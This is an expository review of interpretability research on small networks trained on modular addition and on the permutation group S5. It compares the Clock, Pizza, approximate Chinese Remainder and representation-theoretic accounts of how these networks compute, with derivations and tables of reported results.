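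Using several frequencies helps because each has trouble with different pairs of numbers. The constant-attention network relies mainly on frequencies 3, 15 and 17. Two numbers are nearly opposite when they are 10 apart for frequency 3, 2 apart for frequency 15, and 26 apart for frequency 17. The table compares two questions with the same answer, giving the three waves equal weight for simplicity.

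| | 21 + 21 | 20 + 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza height at k = 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Pizza height at k = 15 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Pizza height at k = 17 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Lead of the right answer under Pizza | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Lead of the right answer under Clock | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Zhong and colleagues also found a second circle for each of the three, at twice the frequency. Averaging two points on the doubled circle gives cos(w_k(a − b)) times the point for a + b, with no absolute value needed. The network uses this with a minus sign, so it adds the logit

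−cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which is strongest in the right direction exactly where the first circle fails. These accompanying circles matter little by the end of training, since removing them only lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early to cover for the weak pairs and that weight decay later prunes their role, leaving them visible in the embedding.

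This might explain the little-used sixth frequency, 31, in the main network's embedding. Doubling the key frequency 41 gives 82, which is the same wave as 31 because 113 − 82 = 31. The match could be a coincidence, since five of the 51 other frequencies are doubles of a key frequency. But it fits Zhong and colleagues' observation of a Pizza-like pattern that appeared early in the training of a standard-attention network and gradually faded.

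### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues distinguish the algorithms with two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b, averaged over sampled inputs and answers. It is high when a small change to the embedding of a would affect the logit in much the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread of those logits over all pairs. It is low when a − b largely determines the logit, as in Pizza.

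| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the six largest components of the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

The gradient result rules out Clock for the constant-attention network, but it is only weak evidence for Pizza, because a network that receives almost nothing but the sum of two embeddings must treat them almost symmetrically, whatever it computes afterward. For an ideal Clock, the similarity of the gradients is cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages to zero, so the 33% similarity in the standard-attention network suggests that it is not a pure Clock either.

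Circle isolation provides better evidence. Zhong and colleagues kept only two of the embedding's principal components (the directions along which it varies most), which together form one circle. Unlike the frequency filters on the logits, this changes the input to the neurons. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as Pizza predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The 99.7% above is higher, presumably because that test left the rest of the embedding in place. The accuracy of the standard-attention network did not depend on a − b.

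"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares the logits of the isolated circles with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75.4% to 75.6%. This is the strongest result in the paper because the comparison covers all 59 × 59 × 59 logits and shows a close match to a specific prediction.

Zhong and colleagues mixed standard and constant attention to find out when each algorithm appears. An attention rate of 1 means standard attention, 0 means constant attention, and values in between give a weighted mixture. At a width of 128, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the rate rose. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher rate. The researchers attribute this to the linear layers becoming more capable with width, while each head still contributes only a single number as its attention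 weight. At a width of 1,024, they obtained a Pizza network with full standard attention after several tries.

This map leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the criterion for circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others formed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues reproduced such curves by plotting two components with different frequencies against each other, and say this resolves the puzzle. The explanation must be incomplete, because the criterion checks the components one at a time, and two clean waves of different frequencies would pass it. The excluded networks must have components that mix frequencies or aren't waves.

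### What the earlier checks would have found

Restricted loss in effect averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum, and those pairs run through every possible difference a − b once. Over all the differences, |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| averages 2/π, or about 0.637. The filter therefore turns Pizza logits into

(2/π) cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock logit at 64% of its height.

Restricted loss cannot distinguish the two algorithms. A Pizza network should even improve under the filter, because averaging restores the waves for the weak pairs. The main network's improvement therefore fits either algorithm. During training, a falling restricted loss shows that waves in a + b are growing, but not how the network produces them.

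The fit of the cosine formula is more informative. Clock gives each wave a fixed height, so when applied to Pizza logits it misses the variation in height. The share of variance it explains is the square of the average height divided by the average squared height:

(2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 81%.

The same value holds for a sum of several frequencies, because waves of different frequencies over the answers are perpendicular. Zhong and colleagues scaled the formula and the logits to equal variance instead of fitting the height, which lowers the ideal value to about 80%, slightly above the 75% they measured.

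In the main network, the Clock formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and single terms in a + b explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the dot products. Both are well above the 81% expected for an ideal Pizza, so the outputs are much closer to Clock. They may still depend somewhat on a − b. If uneven heights account for all of the unexplained 5% and follow a single wave in a − b, they could vary by about a third of their average in either direction. In an ideal Pizza, they range from almost zero to 57% above the average.

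A near-perfect fit to the Clock formula would not prove that a network multiplies. If a Pizza network added its accompanying circle at 0.42 times the strength of the first, the combined height would stay between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, and the Clock formula would explain about 99% of the variance. The constant-attention network's architecture allows this, but the network does little of it, since its logits still depend strongly on a − b.

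We can't tell from the embedding which of the two algorithms a network uses, because both start from the same circles. Embeddings can also differ between architectures for reasons other than the algorithm. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 and measured how much of the embedding's Fourier energy (the sum of its squared coefficients) lies in the five frequencies with the most energy.

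| Network | Share of energy in five frequencies | The five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 98.5% | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 |
| MLP with ReLU | 75.6% | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 |
| MLP with GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU | 74.7% | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 |

Manir and Rupa suggest that attention pushes a network toward fewer frequencies. One of the transformer's five frequencies is 0, a constant, so it uses four waves. Their explanation is possible, but each row comes from one training run, and the transformer had a different optimizer and a much higher weight decay setting than the MLPs. Their results on speed show how much the settings matter. The transformer took 1.11 times as long as the MLP to grok in one comparison and 1.90 times as long when each had its best weight decay.

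The MLPs start by adding the two embeddings, much as the Pizza algorithm does. But a quarter of their embedding energy lies outside the top five frequencies, so a sparse spectrum does not indicate which algorithm a network uses.

### One algorithm resembling the Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13. A sum that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a sum that leaves remainder 10 on division by 13 is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, which here means the numbers we reach from a starting point by repeatedly adding a fixed divisor of the modulus.

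A prime modulus P has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the definition. A wave of frequency k moves forward by exactly 1/P of a cycle with each step of size d, where d is the number for which k × d leaves remainder 1 on division by P. An approximate coset consists of all the numbers within a given number of these steps from a starting point. If the wave is near its peak at the starting point, it is also high a few steps away.

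For the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues, the steps at frequencies 3, 15 and 17 are 20, 4 and 7. Going two steps in each direction from 42, modulo 59, gives these sets:

| Frequency | Step | Approximate coset around 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2, 22, 42, 3, 23 |
| 15 | 4 | 34, 38, 42, 46, 50 |
| 17 | 7 | 28, 35, 42, 49, 56 |

Only 42 is in all three. The network doesn't literally intersect the sets, but adding up the waves has a similar effect.

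The main evidence comes from degree-1 fits, which describe the input to a first-layer neuron as one wave in a plus one wave in b, with no products. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons with these fits in ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Accuracy stayed at 100% for a large share of the combinations. In transformers with more than one layer, neurons in the later layers also needed terms in a + b. McCracken and colleagues also examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Neurons from both looked much the same after the inputs were reordered so that each wave had frequency 1.

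McCracken and colleagues also cite the logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies as evidence, because the ordinary theorem splits a modulus into at most about log₂ P factors. The growth was logarithmic in networks with constant attention, standard attention and no attention. An exception is the one-layer MLP that receives one-hot vectors directly, which learns nearly all P/2 frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, and the researchers say they don't know why.

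The fits are informative, but the coset language adds less than it seems to. The definition allows any number of steps, and according to the paper's own appendix, every neuron with a sinusoidal input satisfies the theorem about approximate cosets. The theorem therefore restates the degree-1 fits. The number of frequencies doesn't help distinguish Clock from Pizza either, since both need several frequencies to separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

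The evidence on composite moduli is also mixed. With modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues call strong evidence for their algorithm. With modulus 91, 100,000 MLPs showed no such preference, and they take this as support for replacing exact cosets with approximate ones. Since they interpret both results as support, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the theory.

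None of this contradicts Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues say that quite different Clock and Pizza circuits can carry out their algorithm, and they compare this to two programmers implementing the same search method with different data structures. In causal abstraction terms, their algorithm is a coarser model than Clock or Pizza, and both finer models can be right. To this extent, the two groups disagree about which level of description to call the "algorithm".

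### Whether Clock occurs in practice

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger, factual claim that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally, and that standard and constant attention lead to the same representation.

Their argument starts from the degree-1 fits. The inputs to all the first-layer neurons of one frequency, before the ReLU, can be plotted as one point for each pair (a, b). If each neuron's wave in a has the same phase as its wave in b, the inputs depend only on the two coordinates of A_k + B_k, and the points fill a disc, as the midpoints do in Pizza. If the two phases are unrelated, the inputs preserve A_k and B_k separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock that had finished multiplying before these neurons would give a circle, with one point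 for each sum.

In one frequency group from each of the two published networks, two principal components captured over 99% of the variance, and both plots showed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the pair (a, b) at which each neuron was most active. If the phases match, a should be close to b. This was usually true for both kinds of attention, and their distributions were very similar, with a distance of 0.03, where 0 means identical. The distribution for an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, was at least 0.17 from either, and the MLP's neurons formed a torus. Counting holes in the shapes across a further set of networks, including deeper ones, gave the same grouping.

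The theorem by itself can't show that Clock is absent, because it assumes that every neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which excludes products. Ruling out Clock therefore depends on how well this assumption holds, and it has exceptions with standard attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer neurons also respond to a wave in a + b, so the attention heads must do some multiplication. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity.

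They also recomputed the two measures of Zhong and colleagues, using every combination of inputs and answer for gradient symmetricity instead of a sample of 100. Neither measure separated the two kinds of attention in every case, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity were 0.78 apart, which they label a very strong difference in their table. "The same representation" seems too strong, because the networks are alike in the shape of most neuron inputs but differ in how symmetrically they treat a and b.

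*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a 2025 workshop paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, makes the more moderate claim that both architectures contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and the logits. This is easier to accept, but products in the logits are weak evidence for Clock because any network that adds correctly must have them.

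So part of the dispute is about what "Clock" means. Every accurate network is close to a Clock if the name only means that the logits are waves in a + b − c. A stricter definition requires attention to compute the sine and cosine of the sum before the neurons. Networks with constant attention can't do this, and those with standard attention seem to do it only in part. Usage hasn't settled. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as a Clock, while Nguyen lists Clock, Pizza and the unifying account side by side.

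It remains unclear how much of the multiplication happens before the ReLU. An intervention could test this directly by flipping the sign of one key frequency's component in the output of the attention heads. In Pizza, the flip moves the midpoint to the other side of the center, but the absolute value discards the change, so the logits should stay the same. In a Clock that has already multiplied, the flip would move the peak of that frequency's wave half a turn away from the right answer. None of these papers seems to report such a test.

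## How attention and ReLU neurons multiply the Fourier terms

The addition formulas contain products such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b). A ReLU neuron only clips a weighted sum at zero. If the sum is one wave in a plus one wave in b, as it nearly is for most first-layer neurons, any product has to come from this clipping. In a transformer with trained attention, the attention heads can also produce products, because each head multiplies the information it copies by a weight that depends on a and b.

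### Products from the attention heads

Each head in the main network copies a vector v(a) from the first position and a vector v(b) from the second. If A is the share of the weight that goes to a, the head's output is

A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b).

The equals sign is the same in every question, so the score that a head gives a number depends only on that number. Nanda and colleagues fitted each head's 113 scores with a single wave, which explained between 92.4% and 99.1% of their variance. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, turns the difference between the two scores into A. The differences run from about −5 to 5, and the sigmoid bends over that range. But the ablations showed that replacing it with a straight line works at least as well. With the line, A is one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. On 70 + 50, for example, the fitted formula for the head at frequency 52 gives 23% of the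 attention to 70 and 77% to 50.

Suppose the head also copies the cosine and sine of that same frequency. Write x for w_k a + θ and y for w_k b + θ, where θ is the phase of the head's wave. The output is then the plain average of v(a) and v(b), plus a multiple of (cos x − cos y) times their difference. The sine part of that difference gives

(cos x − cos y)(sin x − sin y) = −(1 − cos(x − y)) sin(x + y),

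and the cosine part gives

(cos x − cos y)² = (1 − cos(x − y))(1 − cos(x + y)).

Both contain a wave in a + b, which the algorithm needs. The wave's height, 1 − cos(w_k(a − b)), is zero when a equals b, because the two vectors are then identical and the weights make no difference. It is greatest when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

Only two of the four heads, those at frequencies 35 and 52, seem to multiply in this way. Each copies almost nothing except waves of its own frequency. The other two heads both use frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so the shares of attention they give to a add up to almost exactly 1. Both copy all five key frequencies in nearly the same amounts, so together they deliver roughly v(a) + v(b), which contains no product. Nanda and colleagues conclude that these two heads amplify the embedding, and speculate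 that weight decay keeps the embedding small enough to make this worthwhile. Their comparison shows that the copied waves match in size, but the products cancel only if the waves also match in direction. Otherwise, these two heads would multiply at frequency 42 as well.

If the amplifier reading is right, the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the neurons.

### Squared activations as an exact case

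The neurons are easier to understand if they square their input instead of applying ReLU. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a full set of weights for such a network, which has no attention and gives each neuron separate weights for a and b. Each neuron's weights are waves of a single frequency w, with phase φ_a over the first input, φ_b over the second, and φ_a + φ_b over the possible answers.

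The neuron's input is cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b). Squaring it gives

Squaring cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b) gives 1 + ½ cos(2wa + 2φ_a) + ½ cos(2wb + 2φ_b) + cos(w(a + b) + φ_a + φ_b) + cos(w(a − b) + φ_a − φ_b).

The fourth term is the useful one. The neuron multiplies everything by its output weight for answer c, cos(wc + φ_a + φ_b), and this turns the fourth term into

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ_a + 2φ_b).

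The first half no longer contains the phases, so every neuron of this frequency adds the same wave, which peaks at the right answer. Every other term still contains φ_a, φ_b or both. For instance, the wave in a − b becomes one wave with phase 2φ_a and another with phase 2φ_b. If the phases are independent and spread evenly around the circle, these other terms cancel when we add up many neurons.

How many neurons this takes depends on the activation. Gromov found that the same weights also work with ReLU, but only in wider networks, and had no proof for that case. Swaroop built networks with cosine weights and random phases for addition modulo 97, and measured their accuracy over 40 random draws:

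| Neurons | Squared activation | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.5% | 4.2% |
| 64 | 95.6% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 99.97% | 74.8% |
| 256 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.99% |

Trained networks come close to this construction. In Gromov's trained networks, the difference between the output phase and φ_a + φ_b clustered sharply around zero. These networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the construction with random phases needed, presumably because training can adjust the phases to improve the cancellation. The phase rule may be unavoidable in some networks. According to a theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a network with squared activations and at least 4(P − 1) neurons must follow the rule if it maximizes its margin, which is roughly the right answer's lead for a given size of weights.

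### What changes when the inputs share a phase

Many networks add the embeddings of a and b first instead of using separate weights for each input. Every neuron then applies the same wave to both inputs, so φ_a = φ_b = φ and the output phase is 2φ.

This spoils part of the cancellation. The second term of the square, ½ cos(2wa + 2φ), now has the same phase as the output weight, so multiplying the two leaves ¼ cos(w(2a − c)). The third term likewise leaves ¼ cos(w(2b − c)). Together they equal ½ cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), and adding the useful wave gives

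½ (1 + cos(w(a − b))) cos(w(a + b − c)).

The wave still peaks at the right answer, but its height now depends on a − b and falls to zero when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle.

He et al. worked out that when a network of this kind uses all frequencies equally, its logits have a peak at a + b and two false peaks, each half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, the answers 6 and 8 each get half the boost that 7 gets. The right answer still has the highest logit, and larger weights can make the network as confident in it as we like.

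### ReLU neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked out the corresponding result for ReLU in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They trained one-layer transformers with P = 59, 512 neurons and constant attention, so only the neurons could multiply the Fourier terms. Their main example has key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

For most neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% in the output weights. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, with an R² above 0.99 at frequency 12. (R² is the FVE of a regression.)

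The neuron's input is again a sum of two cosines, and a school identity rewrites it as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first cosine on the right is the same for every neuron of this frequency, so we can set its size aside until the end. What remains is to add up, over all these neurons, the product

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ).

We can plot this product as a curve against φ. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, the curve's value at that phase sets its height, and the strength of the neuron's weights sets its width. If the rectangles cover the full circle of phases, their total area approximates the area under the curve.

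To calculate that area, let t = w(a + b)/2 + φ and D = w(a + b − c). The second factor becomes cos(2t − D), which equals cos D cos 2t + sin D sin 2t. The sine part contributes nothing, because its positive and negative areas cancel. ReLU(cos t) is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, so the area is

cos D × ∫ cos t cos 2t dt = cos D × ½ ∫ (cos t + cos 3t) dt = cos D × ½ (2 − 2/3) = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)).

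If the first cosine is negative, the ReLU keeps the other half of the wave. This is the same as shifting t by half a turn, which leaves cos 2t and the area unchanged. The total is therefore |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)) times a constant, the formula Zhong and colleagues had proposed for Pizza.

Even five evenly spaced neurons get close. Take the question 0 + 0 and its right answer, 0:

| Phase φ | ReLU(cos φ) | cos 2φ | Height of the rectangle |
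|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 72° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |

The heights add up to 0.5. Each rectangle is a fifth of a turn (1.257 radians) wide, so the total area is 0.628, compared with the exact value of 0.667.

The bend in the ReLU does the essential work. Written as a sum of waves, ReLU(cos t) is

1/π + ½ cos t + (2/3π) cos 2t + smaller terms,

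and the output weights pick out the wave in 2t, which is a wave in a + b. A straight line would return only cos t. He and colleagues carried out an experiment that tests this directly. They trained a network with ReLU and P = 23, then swapped the activation function without any further training. With |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ or the exponential function, the network still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 answers. The cube bends too, but cos³ t contains only cos t and cos 3t, so the wave in 2t is missing. This is better evidence than a good fit to the activations, because it shows which property of the activation the network's answers depend on.

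### How closely the sum matches the integral

Yip and colleagues compared the rectangles with the exact integral on all inputs, and also derived a limit on the error without running through the inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in either direction, so within a rectangle, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass over the neurons and gives a limit that holds for every a, b and c. A further term covers output phases that are not exactly double the input phase.

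| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Here the error is relative to the average size of the integral, so someone who always guessed zero would score 1. (The figures are for the |x|/2 part of the ReLU. It splits into x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 part integrates to zero.)

The actual errors are strong evidence that the integral describes what the neurons add up to. The guaranteed limits on the error are much weaker evidence. They are smaller than the error from guessing zero, but an error of 0.48 in each wave could easily give a wrong answer the highest logit. They also leave out the neurons' biases and the bypass around the neurons, so they don't limit the error in the logits.

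The limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors because they assume that no errors cancel. In the network, crowded rectangles partly make up for a gap next to them, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

The cancellation seems to be a substantial part of how the network works. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and have a standard deviation of 0.049. The phases cover the whole circle, and Yip and colleagues call them roughly uniform, but the gaps are about as irregular as those between independent random phases. With 116 equally strong neurons at random phases, the relative error would typically be around 0.3, several times the network's actual error. Training has presumably coordinated the neurons' strengths with their phases, but the integral alone doesn't describe how.

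The main example is also tidier than many other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 in total:

- In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, leaving aside neurons dominated by a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons broke the pattern.
- Of the 100, 78 had output phases close to double the input phases (an R² above 0.9) at all key frequencies.
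- The 100 networks had 358 key frequencies between them. At 295 of these, or 82%, all the measured errors were below 0.1.

Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained networks. This conclusion seems fair, though only 78 of the 151 pass both the frequency test and the phase test. The account may need changes for the 24 networks with ten or more mismatched neurons. A further test requires the average gap between phases to exceed its standard deviation, and 54 of the 100 passed. Random phases would pass about half the time, so this result is weak evidence either way.

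### Two ways to repair the weak pairs

The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| comes from the shared phases and not from the ReLU. If φ_a and φ_b are independent, the neuron's input is

2 cos(w(a − b)/2 + (φ_a − φ_b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + (φ_a + φ_b)/2),

so each neuron is weak at a different value of a − b, and the weaknesses average out. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, proved that a ReLU neuron then contributes an average of

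(4/3π²) cos(w(a + b − c)),

with no dependence on a − b. Swaroop had calculated the same strength, about 0.135. A network with separate weights for its two inputs can therefore produce Clock-like logits without any attention.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the accuracy of such a network approaches 100% as neurons are added. Their guarantee is extremely loose: for P = 97, it gives no information about accuracy unless the network has nearly five billion neurons, whereas 512 were enough for 99.99% accuracy in Swaroop's experiment. The proof treats every neuron as if it contributed only the small margin of the least helpful frequency, so it leaves out the benefit of combining several frequencies.

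Constant-attention transformers can't use independent phases, because the same weights process both inputs. Yip and colleagues found a different fix in their networks. In about 84% of neurons, the second-largest wave in the input had twice the main frequency. For example, neurons with main frequency 12 also had a wave of frequency 24, and neurons with main frequency 22 had one of frequency 15, which is the same wave as 44 when P = 59. The phase of this second wave was about 2φ + π.

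A wave at twice the frequency doesn't need the bend in the ReLU. The extra half turn gives it a minus sign, so the second waves for a and b add up to

−2 cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b) + 2φ),

which is already a wave in a + b with the right phase for the output weights. The x/2 part of the ReLU passes it straight through, and after summing over neurons it adds a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits. This is the contribution that Zhong and colleagues had traced to the accompanying circles in the embedding.

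(The main text of Yip and colleagues derives this term by passing the second wave through a ReLU of its own. A real neuron clips the sum of both waves, so the argument from the x/2 part is safer. Their appendix treats the two waves together and finds that the total is still cos(w(a + b − c)) times a height that depends only on a − b.)

The repair shows up in the logits. Yip and colleagues fitted the Clock and Pizza formulas to the main example:

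| Part of the logits | R² of the Clock formula | R² of the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Contribution of the \|x\|/2 part alone | 0.85 | 0.99 |

If the second term is 0.34 times as strong as the first, the Clock formula should have an R² of 0.98 and the Pizza formula an R² of about 0.89, close to what Yip and colleagues measured.

Attention cannot multiply in this network, yet the network's logits fit Clock at 95%, better than the main network's do. The main network's fit therefore isn't evidence that its attention heads do the multiplying. The repair is much stronger here than in the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed.

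### Networks with trained attention

It is unclear how much of this account carries over to the main network. There, two attention heads supply products at frequencies 35 and 52 that are strongest for opposite inputs, and the neurons could supply the rest by clipping. Replacing the sigmoid with a line doesn't test whether the two sources complement each other, because the line preserves the products. Fixing the attention shares in those two heads at one half would remove the products. If the products matter, the waves at 35 and 52 should then weaken for nearly opposite pairs, while the other three frequencies should change much less.

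Frequencies 14, 41 and 42 are harder to explain. If the amplifier reading is right, the neurons receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings at these frequencies, so the inputs share a phase and the Pizza factor should appear. A single wave in a + b would then explain about 81% of the variance in the dot products that W_L uses. Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 97%, so something must be making the wave's height more even across inputs.

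The embedding's little-used sixth frequency is the double of frequency 41, so it could do this there. The embedding has no appreciable wave at 28 or 29, the doubles of 14 and 42. Frequency 42 might get its products from the two amplifying heads, if what they copy doesn't quite match. Neither explanation is available for frequency 14. Its fit is the lowest of the five, as one might expect if nothing repairs its weak pairs, but at 93% it is still far above what clipping alone would give.

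## The representation account of networks trained on finite groups

Modular addition is one of many tasks with the same mathematical structure. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on several others and proposed a general algorithm that includes the Fourier algorithm as a special case. Most of their detailed evidence comes from a network that combines rearrangements of five objects, a task with no obvious circles or waves.

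### Groups and permutations

The rule for combining elements in a group is associative, so (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, leaves every element it combines with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. In addition modulo 113, the identity is 0 and the inverse of 7 is 106.

The permutations of five objects form a group called S5. If the objects are books on a shelf, each permutation moves the books between positions in a fixed way, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations. We combine two permutations by carrying out one after the other, and ab means b first and then a.

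The order matters, unlike in addition. Let a swap the books in positions 1 and 2, and let b swap those in positions 2 and 3. Then ab, which applies b first, turns ABCDE into ACBDE and then CABDE, while ba turns it into BACDE and then BCADE.

We can build any permutation from swaps of two books. The ways to build a given permutation either all use an even number of swaps or all use an odd number. The sign of the permutation is +1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd, and the sign of ab is the product of the signs of a and b.

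### Representations, irreps and characters

A representation assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements:

ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b).

The sign is a representation with 1 × 1 matrices. A larger representation uses a 5 × 5 matrix for each permutation, with a single 1 in every row and column, which rearranges a list of five numbers as the permutation rearranges the books. This representation splits into two smaller ones. One acts on lists of five equal numbers, which never change, and the other acts on lists that add up to zero, which still do after any rearrangement. The lists that add up to zero have four degrees of freedom, so a 4 × 4 matrix describes what each permutation does to them. No change of coordinates splits these 4 × 4 matrices further, so they form an irreducible representation, or irrep, called the standard irrep.

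S5 has seven irreps. Besides the sign and the standard irrep, there is a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything, and a standard-sign irrep that multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Two more have 5 × 5 matrices and one has 6 × 6 matrices. Together, the seven have

1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120

matrix entries, as many as S5 has elements. Each entry is a function on the group, and these 120 functions are perpendicular building blocks for any list of 120 numbers, as sines and cosines are for a list of 113. An irrep therefore plays the part that a frequency plays in modular addition.

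In modular addition itself, frequencies and irreps are the same thing. The irrep for frequency k assigns the number n a rotation through the angle w_k n, with the rows

cos(w_k n), −sin(w_k n)

sin(w_k n), cos(w_k n).

Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for a + b. Its first column is the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b), so one matrix multiplication carries out both addition formulas.

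The character of an irrep is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. At frequency k, the character of n is 2 cos(w_k n). For the standard irrep of S5, the character of a permutation is the number of books it leaves in place, minus 1.

### The algorithm for any group

Chughtai and colleagues call their algorithm group composition via representations. For each irrep that the network uses, it has three steps:

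1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. This trace is the character of abc⁻¹.

The network then adds the scores from its irreps and picks the highest total. In modular addition, abc⁻¹ is a + b − c, so the score at frequency k is 2 cos(w_k(a + b − c)), twice the wave in the Fourier algorithm.

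If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity. Its matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its trace is d, the number of rows. No other candidate can score higher. In suitable coordinates, the matrices of a finite group preserve lengths, so each column has length 1 and no diagonal entry exceeds 1. The trace can therefore reach d only if every diagonal entry is 1, in which case all the other entries are 0.

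Some irreps give several candidates the top score. The sign irrep, for example, gives it to all 60 candidates with the right sign. The standard irrep gives it to only one candidate because it is faithful, meaning different permutations have different matrices.

For the standard irrep, the score of c is the number of books that c and ab put in the same position, minus 1. The table shows the scores of all 120 candidates.

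| Effect of abc⁻¹ | Candidates | Standard | Sign | Standard plus sign | Standard-sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (c is right) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Swaps two books | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Cycles three books | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Makes two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycles four books | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cycles three, swaps the other two | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
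| Cycles all five | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The standard irrep alone gives the right answer a lead of 2 over the closest wrong answers. Adding the sign irrep increases the lead to 3, because those answers all have the opposite sign. Irreps reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere, as frequencies do in modular addition.

### Two irreps in the S5 network

The main S5 network has no attention. It has separate embeddings for a and b, because order matters, and a single layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40% of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 epochs, with weight decay. It learned the sign irrep around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Test loss dropped suddenly later, between epochs 87,000 and 120,000, after restricted loss had started to fall.

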